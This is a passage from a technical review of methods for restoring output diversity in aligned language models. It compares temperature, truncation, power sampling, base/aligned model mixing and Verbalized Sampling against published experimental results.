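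If the power law held for junk tokens too, cancelling the exponent would not cause this problem. Suppose a base model gives junk a total probability of 0.01%. Sharpening with γ = 2 would reduce that to about one part in five trillion, and sampling at T = 2 would restore it to 0.01%. The problem arises only if the aligned model gives junk more probability than the power law predicts, or if someone sets the temperature above γ. The first seems quite likely, because reinforcement learning scores responses the model has written, and those almost never contain junk, so training gives little direct feedback on how improbable junk should be.

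### Gaps too large for the setting

For some prompts, the aligned model favours one answer so strongly that no temperature on offer makes much difference. Jang and colleagues read GPT-4o's token probabilities after asking it to draw from a stated distribution. The table gives the gap in log-probability between its top two answers, with the temperature that would put those two in the requested ratio and the odds that would remain at T = 2. (The last two columns are calculated from the gaps, and the two largest temperatures match the researchers' own estimates.)

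| Requested split | Gap (nats) | Temperature needed | Odds at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 3.75 | 7.3 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 50/50 | 9.21 | none | 100 to 1 |
| 70/30 | 14.75 | 17 | 1,600 to 1 |
| 40/30/15/10/5 | over 16 | over 55 | over 2,900 to 1 |

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2. At that setting, a model asked to choose B 30% of the time would choose it about once in 1,600 tries, and no finite temperature would produce an even split.

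Stating the distribution made the gap larger. Without the instruction, the gap was 6.5 nats between the two options in the 70/30 task and zero in the five-way task. Jang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses a stated distribution to identify a single answer. If so, much of the 14.75-nat gap comes from how the model responds to this kind of request rather than from typicality bias.

Some interfaces have capped the temperature below 2. In 2024, Anthropic's accepted only values from 0 to 1, and OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 for o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Temperatures below 1 sharpen a model's distribution and those above 1 flatten it, so neither limit allowed flattening.

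People who run an open model themselves can choose any temperature, but very high values make the sampler produce junk tokens. If the 50,000 junk tokens from the earlier example are added to the 70/30 task with a gap of 14.75 nats, a temperature of about 17 would put A and B in the right ratio, but the sampler would produce either of them only about once in 11,000 draws and junk the rest of the time.

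When a task has a known list of permitted answers, a program can easily avoid this problem by taking only the probabilities of those answers and applying the temperature to them. This doesn't work for jokes or stories, because nobody can list the permitted answers in advance.

### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

The usual defence against junk is truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before the sampler draws one. Two rules are common:

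- *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 95%.
- *Min-p* keeps every token that is at least some fraction as likely as the top one, such as a tenth.

Top-p and min-p both remove the junk at a temperature of 1. In the example with one sensible token, that token has 99.99% of the probability, so top-p keeps it alone. If the sampler raises the temperature to 2 before applying either rule, the sensible token's share falls to 31%. Top-p then keeps adding junk tokens until the total reaches 95%, which lets in about 46,000 of the 50,000. Min-p still removes all of them, because each is more than 20,000 times less likely than the top token. Applying top-p before raising the temperature also solves the problem.

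Truncation can't bring back an answer that the aligned model has made very unlikely. With a threshold of 0.1, min-p at T = 2 keeps only tokens within 4.6 nats of the most likely one. Of the four gaps that Jang and colleagues measured, only the smallest is within that limit, so in the other three tasks min-p would remove the second answer and leave the model with even less variety than before.

The same thing can happen in fiction. In the earlier story about Billy, the spaceship was still about 150 times less likely than the hotel at T = 2. Min-p would remove the spaceship, so Billy would wake up in a hotel every time. A lower threshold would keep the spaceship, but it would also keep more unsuitable tokens. Truncation depends only on probability, and after strong sharpening a good but unusual word can be as improbable as a mediocre one.

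Researchers also disagree about how much min-p helps in practice. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced it in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), reported that it improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) and concluded that it does not support those claims. In their benchmark tests, min-p did no better than other samplers when all had the same amount of tuning. The arithmetic above holds either way, and min-p does remove junk at high temperatures, but this may not matter much if people get equally good text from a moderate temperature with top-p.

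### Poems

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash continue poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. They measured diversity with embeddings and used an AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to score quality.

The paper's plots show diversity scores of no more than about 20% for GPT-4.1 and somewhat lower ones for Gemini. These include results from prompts designed to increase variety, so a plain request at a higher temperature scored no higher. The Llama 3.1 70B base model scored 45.4%, more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a temperature of 1.4 does not seem to bring either model close to a base model's diversity.

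Gemini's quality scores all lie within about one point of each other, so the higher temperatures barely lowered them. GPT-4.1's scores vary much more. At least for Gemini, a temperature of 1.4 does not seriously degrade the text, and higher settings might add more variety, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

More varied text is also not necessarily more creative. Mattei and Loureiro cite an experiment in which temperature correlated only very weakly with the creativity of the text.

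### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who simulate surveys describe a person to the model, have it answer a question as that person, and repeat this for many people. Jang and colleagues tried four temperatures on 13 opinion questions, with 100 simulated people per question, and measured the total variation distance between the simulated answers and the real survey results.

| Temperature | Mean distance |
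|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.490 |
| 1.0 | 0.479 |
| 1.3 | 0.471 |
| 1.5 | 0.463 |

The distance falls steadily as the temperature rises, but not by much. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced it by 0.016, which is close to the noise, since a second run at the standard settings scored 0.489 instead of 0.479. The distance also fell by 0.015 at T = 1.5 in a separate test on 20 questions, so the effect is probably real. It is small compared with the 0.106 reduction the researchers got on the same 13 questions by varying the wording, the order of the options and the position of the description in the prompt.

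Setting top-p to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 changed the distance by at most 0.007. This is expected, since truncation can only remove answers and too few remain already.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) ran a larger experiment with 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries. The main measure was the spread of the model's answers divided by the spread of real people's answers, so a score of 1 means the two spreads are equal. Ziaei used DPO to fine-tune two models on other questions from the survey, then tested them at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

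| Model | Spread at T = 0 | Spread at T = 1 | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 7.1% |

Part of the last column is noise, because repeating the Qwen run at T = 0 changed 1.3% of its answers. The Wasserstein distance from the human answers hardly changed for either model. For the seven countries outside the rich West, the spread of Tulu's answers stayed at about a third of the spread of human answers at every temperature.

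Ziaei concludes that temperature does not recover the lost spread within the range tested, but that range stopped at 1, and temperatures up to 1 can't flatten a distribution. The experiment therefore shows that the narrowness was already in the model's own probabilities and did not come from the sampler. Testing whether a higher temperature can undo sharpening would require values above 1.

The result still gives some idea of what higher temperatures could do. If a typical Tulu answer had a 96% favourite and a single 4% alternative, T = 2 would raise the alternative to about 17%. Some answers are probably much more certain than that and others less, so a single temperature would change the more certain ones very little and might flatten the others too much.

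The Llama 3.1 70B base model, from which Tulu was trained, scored 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's do, and it isn't a perfect guide to the right amount of spread here either.

### Mathematics

Repeated attempts at hard mathematics problems give a more practical measure of useful variety. The standard score, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a higher temperature restores useful variety, it should raise this score when k is large.

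In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B base model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training made the model's responses much more alike. Among 16 responses to a problem, the average number of different openings fell from 15.6 to 3.2. The researchers then varied the trained model's temperature, with top-p fixed at 0.95.

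| Model and temperature | Pass@256 |
|---|---|
| Trained, T = 0.4 | 58.25% |
| Trained, T = 0.6 | 61.40% |
| Trained, T = 0.8 | 59.10% |
| Base, T = 0.6 | 61.64% |

The best temperature was the one the researchers were already using, and it did no better than the base model. But the drop in score between temperatures 0.6 and 0.8 is fewer than three problems out of 120, which is weak evidence that a higher temperature hurts. All three temperatures were also below 1, so they all sharpened the trained model's distribution. The training used no human preferences, so typicality bias can't have caused this narrowing.

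Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested a wider range of temperatures, from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They sampled 1,024 attempts per problem at each temperature above zero, using four Qwen3 models and five sets of problems in mathematics, programming and social reasoning. The average share of correct attempts was nearly the same at every temperature, and they found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning.

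Combining temperatures did help. Counting a problem as solved if any temperature solved it raised the score by an average of 7.3 points compared with 1,024 attempts at T = 0.6. For Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME problems, the score rose from 60% to 73.3%.

Part of this gain could be luck, because the combined score uses about 12 times as many attempts. In one example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in seven. To check for this, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 attempts at T = 0.7 on the 2025 AIME problems. The extra attempts produced some new correct answers, but an AI judge found the reasoning behind them invalid. Mixing temperatures raised the score by 6.7 points in that comparison, or two problems out of 30. So different temperatures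 probably do suit different problems, but the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that a model's chance of solving a question usually has a single peak as the temperature varies. For some questions the peak is at zero, and for others at a positive temperature that depends on how hard the question is. Using one temperature for everything typically underperforms, but adjusting it to the number of attempts recovers much of the loss. This makes sense because the likeliest answer is the best choice for a single attempt, while hundreds of attempts leave room to try unlikely answers.

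### Choosing a temperature for each prompt

Even someone who accepts the sharpening account would find it hard to choose a temperature. Estimating γ requires the base model's probabilities, which users of closed models don't have. The best temperature for opinion questions varied from one question to the next, and the four GPT-4o tasks would need values from 7 to over 55, or none at all. A temperature that is too low for one prompt can therefore produce junk on another.

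A model can learn to choose its own temperature. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, added a small network to Llama 3.0 8B Instruct that uses the model's last internal state to pick a temperature, either once per prompt or for each token. They generated several responses at different temperatures and scored them with a reward model or by checking the answer. They then trained the network to make the temperatures used for the best response more likely and those used for the worst less likely, keeping the rest of the model fixed.

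The network learned to use low temperatures for mathematics and higher ones for creative writing, and it outperformed every fixed temperature tested. Because it chooses a temperature for each token, it can also sample conservatively in one part of a response and more freely in another. But the training rewards individual responses, so it favours whatever temperature produces the highest-scoring one. If the reward model shares the raters' typicality bias, that temperature could easily be lower than the one needed to restore the base model's variety.

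## Sampling by whole-response probability or with the base model's help

Sampling whole responses at temperature γ would give the inverted distribution, π_a(y)^(1/γ). Its normalising constant is a sum too long to compute, but a sampler can avoid it by comparing two responses at a time. Karan and Du do this with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm for sampling from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown.

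### Accepting and rejecting responses

Let p be the model's distribution over responses and p(y)^k, rescaled to sum to one, the target. The sampler starts with one response from the model and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a position in the response at random.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the model write the rest again.
3. Switch to the new response with the probability below, and otherwise keep the old one.

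min(1, [p(new)^k · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^k · q(new | old)])

Here q(new | old) is the probability that the first two steps turn the old response into the new one. The unknown constant cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. After enough rounds, the current response is close to a random draw from the target.

Karan and Du use k = 4 to sharpen models for maths, programming and science questions. They build each response in blocks of 192 tokens and run ten rounds on the text so far before adding the next block. Their maths answers average 679 tokens, and at that length the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

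To flatten an aligned model instead, set k to 1/γ and let the aligned model write the proposals at a temperature of 1. The shared beginning cancels, and the acceptance probability becomes

min(1, (π_a(new) / π_a(old))^(1/γ − 1))

The exponent is negative whenever γ is above 1, so the sampler always accepts a response less likely than the current one. At γ = 2, it accepts a response 100 times as likely as the current one with probability 10%.

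This rule works only if every change can also happen in reverse. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that Karan and Du's implementation breaks this condition, because each rewrite stops at the current response's length, so responses can shrink but never grow. In a toy example, this keeps the sampler at a total variation distance of about 0.5 from its target, however long it runs. Letting every rewrite run to a fixed maximum length removes the error. Flattening would need the same fix, since it shifts probability towards unlikely responses, which are often long.

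### Waiting for a rare response

A collapsed model rarely generates the responses that flattening is meant to restore. In the earlier example with two openings, where A has one continuation and B has 100, the aligned model opens with B only 1% of the time at γ = 2.

Suppose the sampler always rewrites from the first token. Starting from A, it proposes B after about 100 proposals and accepts it immediately. After that, nearly every proposal is A again. But the A response is 10,000 times as likely as any single B response, so the sampler accepts A only 1% of the time and stays with B for about 100 proposals. This produces the even split that token temperature couldn't, but each switch takes about 100 proposals.

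The same applies to any response with a probability of 0.01, and rarer ones take longer. If one in 22,000 of the aligned model's stories is about a spaceship, the first one takes about 22,000 complete rewrites to appear. Choosing the rewrite position at random makes this even slower, because only one proposal in 200 rewrites the first token of a 200-token response. Karan and Du warn that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in the worst case, and ten rounds per block would be far too few here.

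*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) makes sharpening more efficient by restarting mostly at tokens where the model is uncertain. This would probably backfire for flattening, because if a model assigns 99% probability to its opening, the sampler would rarely restart early enough to change it.

Proposals can also be drawn at a higher token temperature, as long as the acceptance rule accounts for it. At T = 2, B would appear in 9% of proposals, cutting the wait to about 11 proposals. But a higher token temperature also produces more junk, and a rule based only on probability can't distinguish a good unusual response from a bad one. In the earlier example with 50,000 junk tokens, replacing a sensible token with a junk one makes a response about 500 million times less likely, even if the rest of the text is equally likely either way. At γ = 2, the sampler would accept the junk response immediately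 and then accept a sensible replacement only about 4 or 5 times in 100,000 tries.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of coherence, describing whole-response temperature as tending to preserve fluency. That seems plausible for small changes in temperature, but if the flattened distribution itself contains incoherent text, even a perfect sampler will produce it.

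### Faster samplers

*Power-SMC* uses sequential Monte Carlo to develop many candidate responses in parallel, normally 64. Each candidate has a weight that corrects for the difference between token temperature and whole-response temperature. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler draws a new set of the same size from the current candidates in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy high-weight candidates and drop low-weight ones. It then resets the weights. At the end, it returns one candidate, also drawn in proportion to weight.

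For flattening, the candidates would use token temperature T = γ, and each step would multiply a candidate's weight by c_t, the constant that token temperature divides by. In the two-opening example, about 6 of 64 candidates would open with B at T = 2. Each of those would have ten times the weight of a candidate that opened with A, so the two groups would have equal total weight.

In tests of sharpening, this method took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis–Hastings. But it can only copy candidates it already has. At T = 2, about one story in 150 would be about the spaceship, so roughly 65% of runs would start with no spaceship story among the 64 candidates and could never return one.

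Scalable Power Sampling, by Ji and colleagues, samples several trial continuations for each of the most likely next tokens. It estimates how much to favour each token by averaging p^(k−1) over its continuations, where p is a continuation's probability, and runs more than ten times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings. When k is above 1, no trial can contribute more than 1 to the average. When k is below 1, the rarest continuations contribute the most, and a few trials will usually miss them. If an opening has one continuation with 99% probability and 100 others that share the remaining 1% equally, the rare ones account for half of the correct total at k = 1/2, but eight trials would miss all of them 92% of the time.

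A simpler approach is to draw a pool of ordinary responses and weight each by p^(k−1). *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) uses this weighting to sharpen votes among answers. With γ = 2, the weights of two long responses 30 nats apart in log-probability would differ by a factor of more than three million, so flattening would nearly always pick the least likely response in the pool. Yang and colleagues also found that the same exponent has little effect on some prompts and a drastic effect on others, so a small mistake in γ could be harmless on one prompt and serious on another.

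These figures for flattening are calculations, because the developers built and tested all these samplers for sharpening. Karan and Du ran their sampler on an aligned model, since one of their three "base models" is instruction-tuned, but it made that model's distribution sharper. Theodoropoulos and colleagues run several chains at different exponents and let them swap responses, which helps the sharper chains escape poor answers, but even their flattest chain has an exponent of at least 1. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also defines the exponent as 1 or more.

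Shih and colleagues came closer to flattening by training the temperature into the model, so later sampling takes no more compute than usual. They weight each training text in proportion to p(y)^(1/T − 1), so that ordinary next-token training moves the model towards p(y)^(1/T). They trained a small character-level model at temperatures from 0.9 to 1.1, which takes the exponent 1/T as low as 0.91. But the gains they report come from lowering the temperature, and their GPT-2 experiments used only temperatures of 0.95 and 0.9.

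Adapting this method to an aligned model could be difficult. Shih and colleagues used ordinary text instead of samples from the model, which is reasonable for a base model. An aligned model would have to supply its own samples, and these would rarely include the missing responses. To keep the weights stable, they also looked only eight tokens ahead with GPT-2, far too few for a story. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) also trains a model to sample from a whole-response power distribution, but again for sharpening.

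Even exact flattening preserves the aligned model's ranking of responses by probability. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, it can therefore match a target distribution's level of diversity without matching the distribution itself. Recovering a different ranking requires information from outside the aligned model.

### Mixing the two models' probabilities

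The obvious source of that information is the base model. Decoding-time Realignment, the method of Liu and colleagues that imitates a change in the KL coefficient, runs the aligned model and its reference model together. At each step it gives every possible next token v the score

λ · log π_a(v | text so far) + (1 − λ) · log π_ref(v | text so far)

and converts the scores back into probabilities. Setting λ to 1 gives the aligned model and setting it to 0 gives the reference model.

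Liu and colleagues tested this mostly as a way to avoid retraining. They trained summarisation models with different KL coefficients and compared these models with mixtures meant to imitate them. An AI judge's preferences were similar for both, even when λ was above 1. Their main experiments measured rewards and win rates, not diversity.

Like retraining with a larger KL coefficient, mixing with λ between 0 and 1 weakens the typicality bias without removing it. The reference in the experiments was a fine-tuned model, so mixing with it can't restore variety lost during that fine-tuning. The method also doubles decoding time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training one model to imitate the mixture.

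Dividing π_a by π_b^(γ−1) over whole responses gives the unbiased distribution, but choosing weights to do this division token by token fails in the two-opening example. The base model gives A and B 50% each, so dividing by its token probabilities leaves the odds unchanged and A stays at 99%. Dividing whole-response probabilities restores the even split, because each B response is 100 times less likely under the base model than the A response. The token-level calculation doesn't account for this difference when the opening is chosen.

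*Mind the Gap* (2025) instead uses a weighted sum of the two models' probabilities, after removing tokens whose probability under the aligned model is too low. With equal weights and no truncation, this would give B 25% in the example, compared with 9% for an equal mixture of log-probabilities. The method increased diversity for every model tested except Llama 3.1 8B. It isn't designed to match any of the three target distributions, and the base model can't restore an answer that truncation has removed.

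### Switching between the models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, have either the base model or the aligned model write each word. Their method, BACo, always takes the first token from the aligned model. At each later word boundary, its best rule chooses the aligned model if that model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, it chooses the base model if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a set threshold, and the aligned model if not. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text. The response can end only where the aligned model's most likely token is the end marker.

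Unlike raising the temperature, sampling from the base model where it is uncertain can restore its odds at an important choice. For example, if Billy is about to wake up in a hotel or a spaceship, the base model is uncertain, so the next token is sampled from it. Its probability for "spaceship" already includes all the stories that could follow, so there is no entropy penalty. The aligned model can then write the more predictable parts. This method needs no estimate of γ, but the complete response does not follow any of the three targets, and the base model's choice may be poor.

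Taking the first token from the aligned model is meant to prevent bad starts, but it also preserves any collapse in that token's distribution. In the two-opening example, A would stay at 99%, and the probabilities for a one-token coin flip would not change.

Wang and colleagues tested BACo on instructions, dialogue and stories, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B. They plotted diversity against quality at different thresholds and averaged the area under the curve over many pairs of measures. BACo scored 0.403, compared with 0.186 for the aligned model at different temperatures. On the instruction-following task, choosing between the models at random scored 0.451, close to the best rule's 0.474, so much of the gain may come simply from using the base model. The random version did worse on diversity of meaning.

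Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model:

| | Aligned | BACo |
|---|---|---|
| Quality out of 5, instructions | 2.83 | 4.04 |
| Quality out of 5, dialogue | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| Judged more diverse, instructions | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| Judged more diverse, dialogue | 36.1% | 63.9% |

BACo's advantage in quality is surprising, because a reward model scored it almost the same as the aligned model (5.85 and 5.93). The aligned Llama model had scored 7.62 at its default settings in a preliminary test, so the annotators may not have seen its best responses. The results for diversity are more convincing, although the annotators' agreement on diversity was only fair.

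The current version of BACo takes 22.9 seconds per response, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model alone, and uses nearly twice the memory. Wang and colleagues warn that more diverse output could include more harmful text, and recommend keeping the usual content filters.

Mixing and switching require the base model's weights. Liu and colleagues note that many open model families, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, provide both base and aligned versions, but users of closed models generally can't apply these methods themselves.

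## Asking the model to state a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs only a change of prompt and so is also usable on closed models. They ask the model for several jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. The list the model returns is a *verbalised distribution*.

Asking a model to state a distribution clearly makes its answers more varied, but there is much weaker evidence that this recovers the base distribution. Asking for a plain list of answers without probabilities often gives most of the same variety.

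### The prompt

The simplest version puts "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before the original request. A longer version asks for structured output, with the text of each response in one field and its estimated probability, from 0 to 1, in another. The paper illustrates the method with these five coffee jokes:

| Joke | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| The latte that went to therapy | 0.15 |
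| The espresso that is a good shot | 0.12 |
| Error 404, coffee not found | 0.07 |
| The cold brew on a gap year | 0.07 |
| Coffee as cheap anger management | 0.06 |

A user who wants several jokes can use all five. Under the theory behind the method, a user who wants only one should draw it at random in proportion to the stated probabilities. These add up to only 0.47, presumably because the rest belongs to unlisted jokes. Dividing each by 0.47 gives the latte joke a 32% chance. Always taking the joke with the highest stated probability would bring back much of the repetition that the method is meant to prevent.

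The prompt can also ask only for unusual responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. In creative writing tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, diversity generally rose as Zhang and colleagues lowered this threshold from 1 to 0.001. But on questions with a limited set of correct answers, the models got more answers wrong as the threshold fell, and below 0.01 they often returned nothing.

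In the first of two further variants, the model writes out its reasoning before the list. In the second, the user asks for five responses and then five more in the same conversation, so the model generates the new responses with the earlier ones in its context.

### The argument from collapsed prompts

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with an extreme case. They assume that the aligned model has collapsed completely, so that for any prompt it always returns the one response that the base model finds most likely. Different prompts have different most likely responses, so the wording of the request still matters. They then prove three claims:

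1. A request for one answer always returns the base model's most likely answer.
2. A request for a list of k different answers always returns the same list. Picking from it at random gives each answer a probability of 1/k.
3. A request for a distribution always returns the same answers y₁, …, y_k with the same stated probabilities p₁, …, p_k. Drawing in those proportions gives answer y_i a probability of p_i. If the list contains every possible answer and each p_i equals π_b(y_i) for the original request, the draws follow the base distribution exactly.

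The third claim also holds approximately when the stated probabilities contain small errors. If every stated probability is within ε of the base probability, then each answer is drawn with a probability within ε of its base probability.

Suppose the base model tells three tied jokes in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. A fully collapsed model asked for one joke always tells the first. Asking it for a list of three and picking one at random gives each joke a third of the draws, which is closer to the base proportions but too even. If the model instead stated probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%, sampling from them would restore the base proportions.

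However, the proof of the third claim sets the stated probabilities equal to the base probabilities. This shows that a verbalised distribution can encode π_b, but not that the model would write those numbers. The argument assumes that the model returns the most likely response to the new prompt, which is whatever list of jokes and probabilities looks most typical. The derivation doesn't connect the probabilities in that list to how often the base model tells each joke when asked for just one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their construction assumes accurate probabilities, and they test that accuracy experimentally.

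The third claim also requires a list of every possible answer, which is easy to produce for US states but impossible for jokes. A fully collapsed model asked for five jokes would return the same five every time, so the effective number of jokes could never exceed five, whatever their probabilities. Real models do vary their lists, but the theory doesn't predict by how much.

The paper's illustration fits the sharpening account poorly, though one illustration is weak evidence. Under that account, the joke a collapsed model keeps telling is the base model's most likely one. When asked directly, the model kept telling a joke about a mugged coffee, but the verbalised distribution leaves that joke out and gives a different one a probability of 15%. 15% also seems far too high for any particular joke from a base model.

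The added variety has a simpler explanation. People rarely repeat an item when they write a list, so a model trained on their text is unlikely to repeat one either. Even a strongly sharpened model that has just written the joke about the mugged coffee will probably write a different joke next. The model doesn't need access to its base probabilities to do this, and asking for a plain list should work about as well.

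### Poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, using nine or ten models. They collected 30 responses per prompt with each method. The list and verbalised prompts produced five responses per call, so those methods needed six calls instead of 30. The table gives the average embedding-based diversity.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
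|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| "Another one" in the same conversation | 14.9% | 26.0% | 57.6% |
| Plain list | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Verbalised distribution | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |
| Verbalised, over several turns | 23.2% | 36.0% | 62.8% |
| Verbalised, with reasoning first | 25.8% | 38.2% | 62.9% |

The basic verbalised prompt gives 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request. But the plain list achieves 66% of that gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Asking for another joke in the same conversation does nearly as well, which suggests that most of the gain for jokes comes from having the earlier ones in the context.

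The benefit of adding probabilities also differs between models. On poems, GPT-4.1 scored 10.6% with either a direct request or a plain list, and 15.2% with a verbalised distribution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 did slightly better with the plain list. The reasoning variant scored highest on all three tasks, but the comparison doesn't include a plain list with reasoning first, so the extra gain may not come from the probabilities.

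A model can score high here even if its output has collapsed severely. The score averages over all 435 pairs among the 30 responses. If a model returned the same five jokes in all six calls, only 75 of those pairs would be identical. Its score would still be 83% of what 30 different jokes would get, assuming that different jokes are equally dissimilar on average in both cases. The repetition may not matter to someone who asks once and wants five different jokes, but it would matter for an app that sends the same request thousands of times.

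Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different two responses were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Both responses in a pair came from the same model, prompt and method.

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | Verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list again accounts for nearly all of the gain. For stories, it adds almost nothing, while the verbalised distribution adds 0.3 points. This is some of the best evidence that asking for probabilities changes what a model writes, but it is weak. Each score is based on 30 pairs from a single model, and most pairs had only one rater, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. The raters judged similarity but not quality.

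After DPO, Tulu 3 70B kept 23.8% of its base model's diversity on poems when asked directly for a poem, and 66.8% when asked to state a distribution of poems. With the stated distribution, its diversity score stayed at about 30% throughout post-training. The method therefore avoided most of the loss from preference training, but not the earlier loss from supervised fine-tuning.

Asking for a plain list probably achieves much of this too. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's own aligned version of the same base model, scored 12.4% on poems with direct requests (27% of the base model's score), 24.2% with a plain list (53%) and 28.0% with a verbalised distribution (62%). None of these percentages measures whether the base model would have written the same poems.

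### What the probabilities add

The creative writing scores weight every response equally, whatever its stated probability, so any advantage over a plain list must come from how the request changes the text. The exact meaning of the number seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions, including a percentage, a confidence score, a perplexity and a negative log-likelihood, and none had a significant overall advantage. Asking for a perplexity still increased diversity, even though a model can hardly work out the perplexity of its own poem by introspection.

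They also used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". They collected 100 answers per question, 20 per call, and compared each answer's frequency with its frequency in RedPajama, a large collection of web text.

| Method | KL divergence | Coverage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 14.43 | 10% | 100% |
| Plain list | 4.27 | 64% | 96% |
| Verbalised distribution | 3.50 | 67% | 96% |

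Most of the improvement again comes with the plain list. A divergence as high as 14 was almost certainly calculated from the web text to the model, and in that direction a single answer missing from the model's output would make the result infinite. The researchers must then have assigned missing answers some tiny probability, and the score depends heavily on how many are missing. Any prompt that produces 20 different answers per call will do well on this measure.

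This test doesn't use the stated probabilities either, which limits how well the method can do. If no list contains repeats, an answer can appear at most five times in 100, so the frequencies can't match web text in which one answer accounts for more than 5% of mentions. Drawing answers in proportion to the stated probabilities would remove this limit.

Zhang and colleagues did use the probabilities in a separate test on US states. They asked each model for every possible answer with its probability, averaged the results over ten runs, and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, compared with 16.2 and 14.9 for direct requests. A list that names every state once has a divergence of 0.44, so nearly all of the improvement comes from naming all the states. The probabilities reduce the remaining divergence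 by about 70%.

That last reduction shows that the stated probabilities contain information. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that web frequency is only a stand-in for the base model's distribution. Washington ranks third in the web text, ahead of Texas, probably because a search for the name also finds the city. A base model asked to name a state might well answer differently. An aligned model could also produce similar numbers from general knowledge about which states are large or famous. A better test would take an open model family and compare the aligned model's stated probabilities with many samples from its base model.

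In another experiment, the stated probabilities did not help. The models played people in conversations where a GPT-4.1 persuader asked them to donate to Save the Children. The researchers compared the final donations with those in 200 real conversations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

| How the model's next reply was chosen | Gap from real donations |
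|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.390 |
| Plain list | 0.287 |
| Five candidates, drawn by stated probability | 0.246 |
| Model decides how many candidates, drawn with equal chances | 0.198 |

The version that didn't use the stated probabilities came closest to the real donations. The last two versions also differ in the number of candidates, so this doesn't prove that using the probabilities made the match worse.

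Simulated dice rolls gave similar results to the other tests. The average KL divergence from a fair die was 0.926 for direct requests, 0.058 for plain lists and 0.027 for verbalised distributions. Plain lists therefore removed 94% of the error seen with direct requests, and asking for probabilities cut the remainder by about half.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues compared the two abilities. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and tried ten kinds of prompt. With eight of these, the model made one draw per call. Some of the eight included feedback on how far the model's earlier draws were from the target, 20 example draws, or a procedure for turning a random number into an answer. The average total variation distance from the targets was at least 0.43 for all eight.

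The other two prompts asked the model to describe the distribution, one as a list of 20 draws and the other as a set of probabilities. Each had an average distance of 0.03.

This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt contained the target distribution and the model only had to repeat it. Part of the remaining 0.03 is sampling noise, since a program drew 200 answers from the stated probabilities before measuring the distance. The result does show that GPT-4o's failure to sample isn't caused by misunderstanding the request.

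The list did as well as the probabilities because it could repeat items. Zhang and colleagues' second claim, that lists give an even spread at best, holds only if every item is different. With repeats, a list of 14 As and 6 Bs expresses a 70/30 split exactly. This works for coin flips and survey answers, but not for jokes, because repeated jokes aren't useful.

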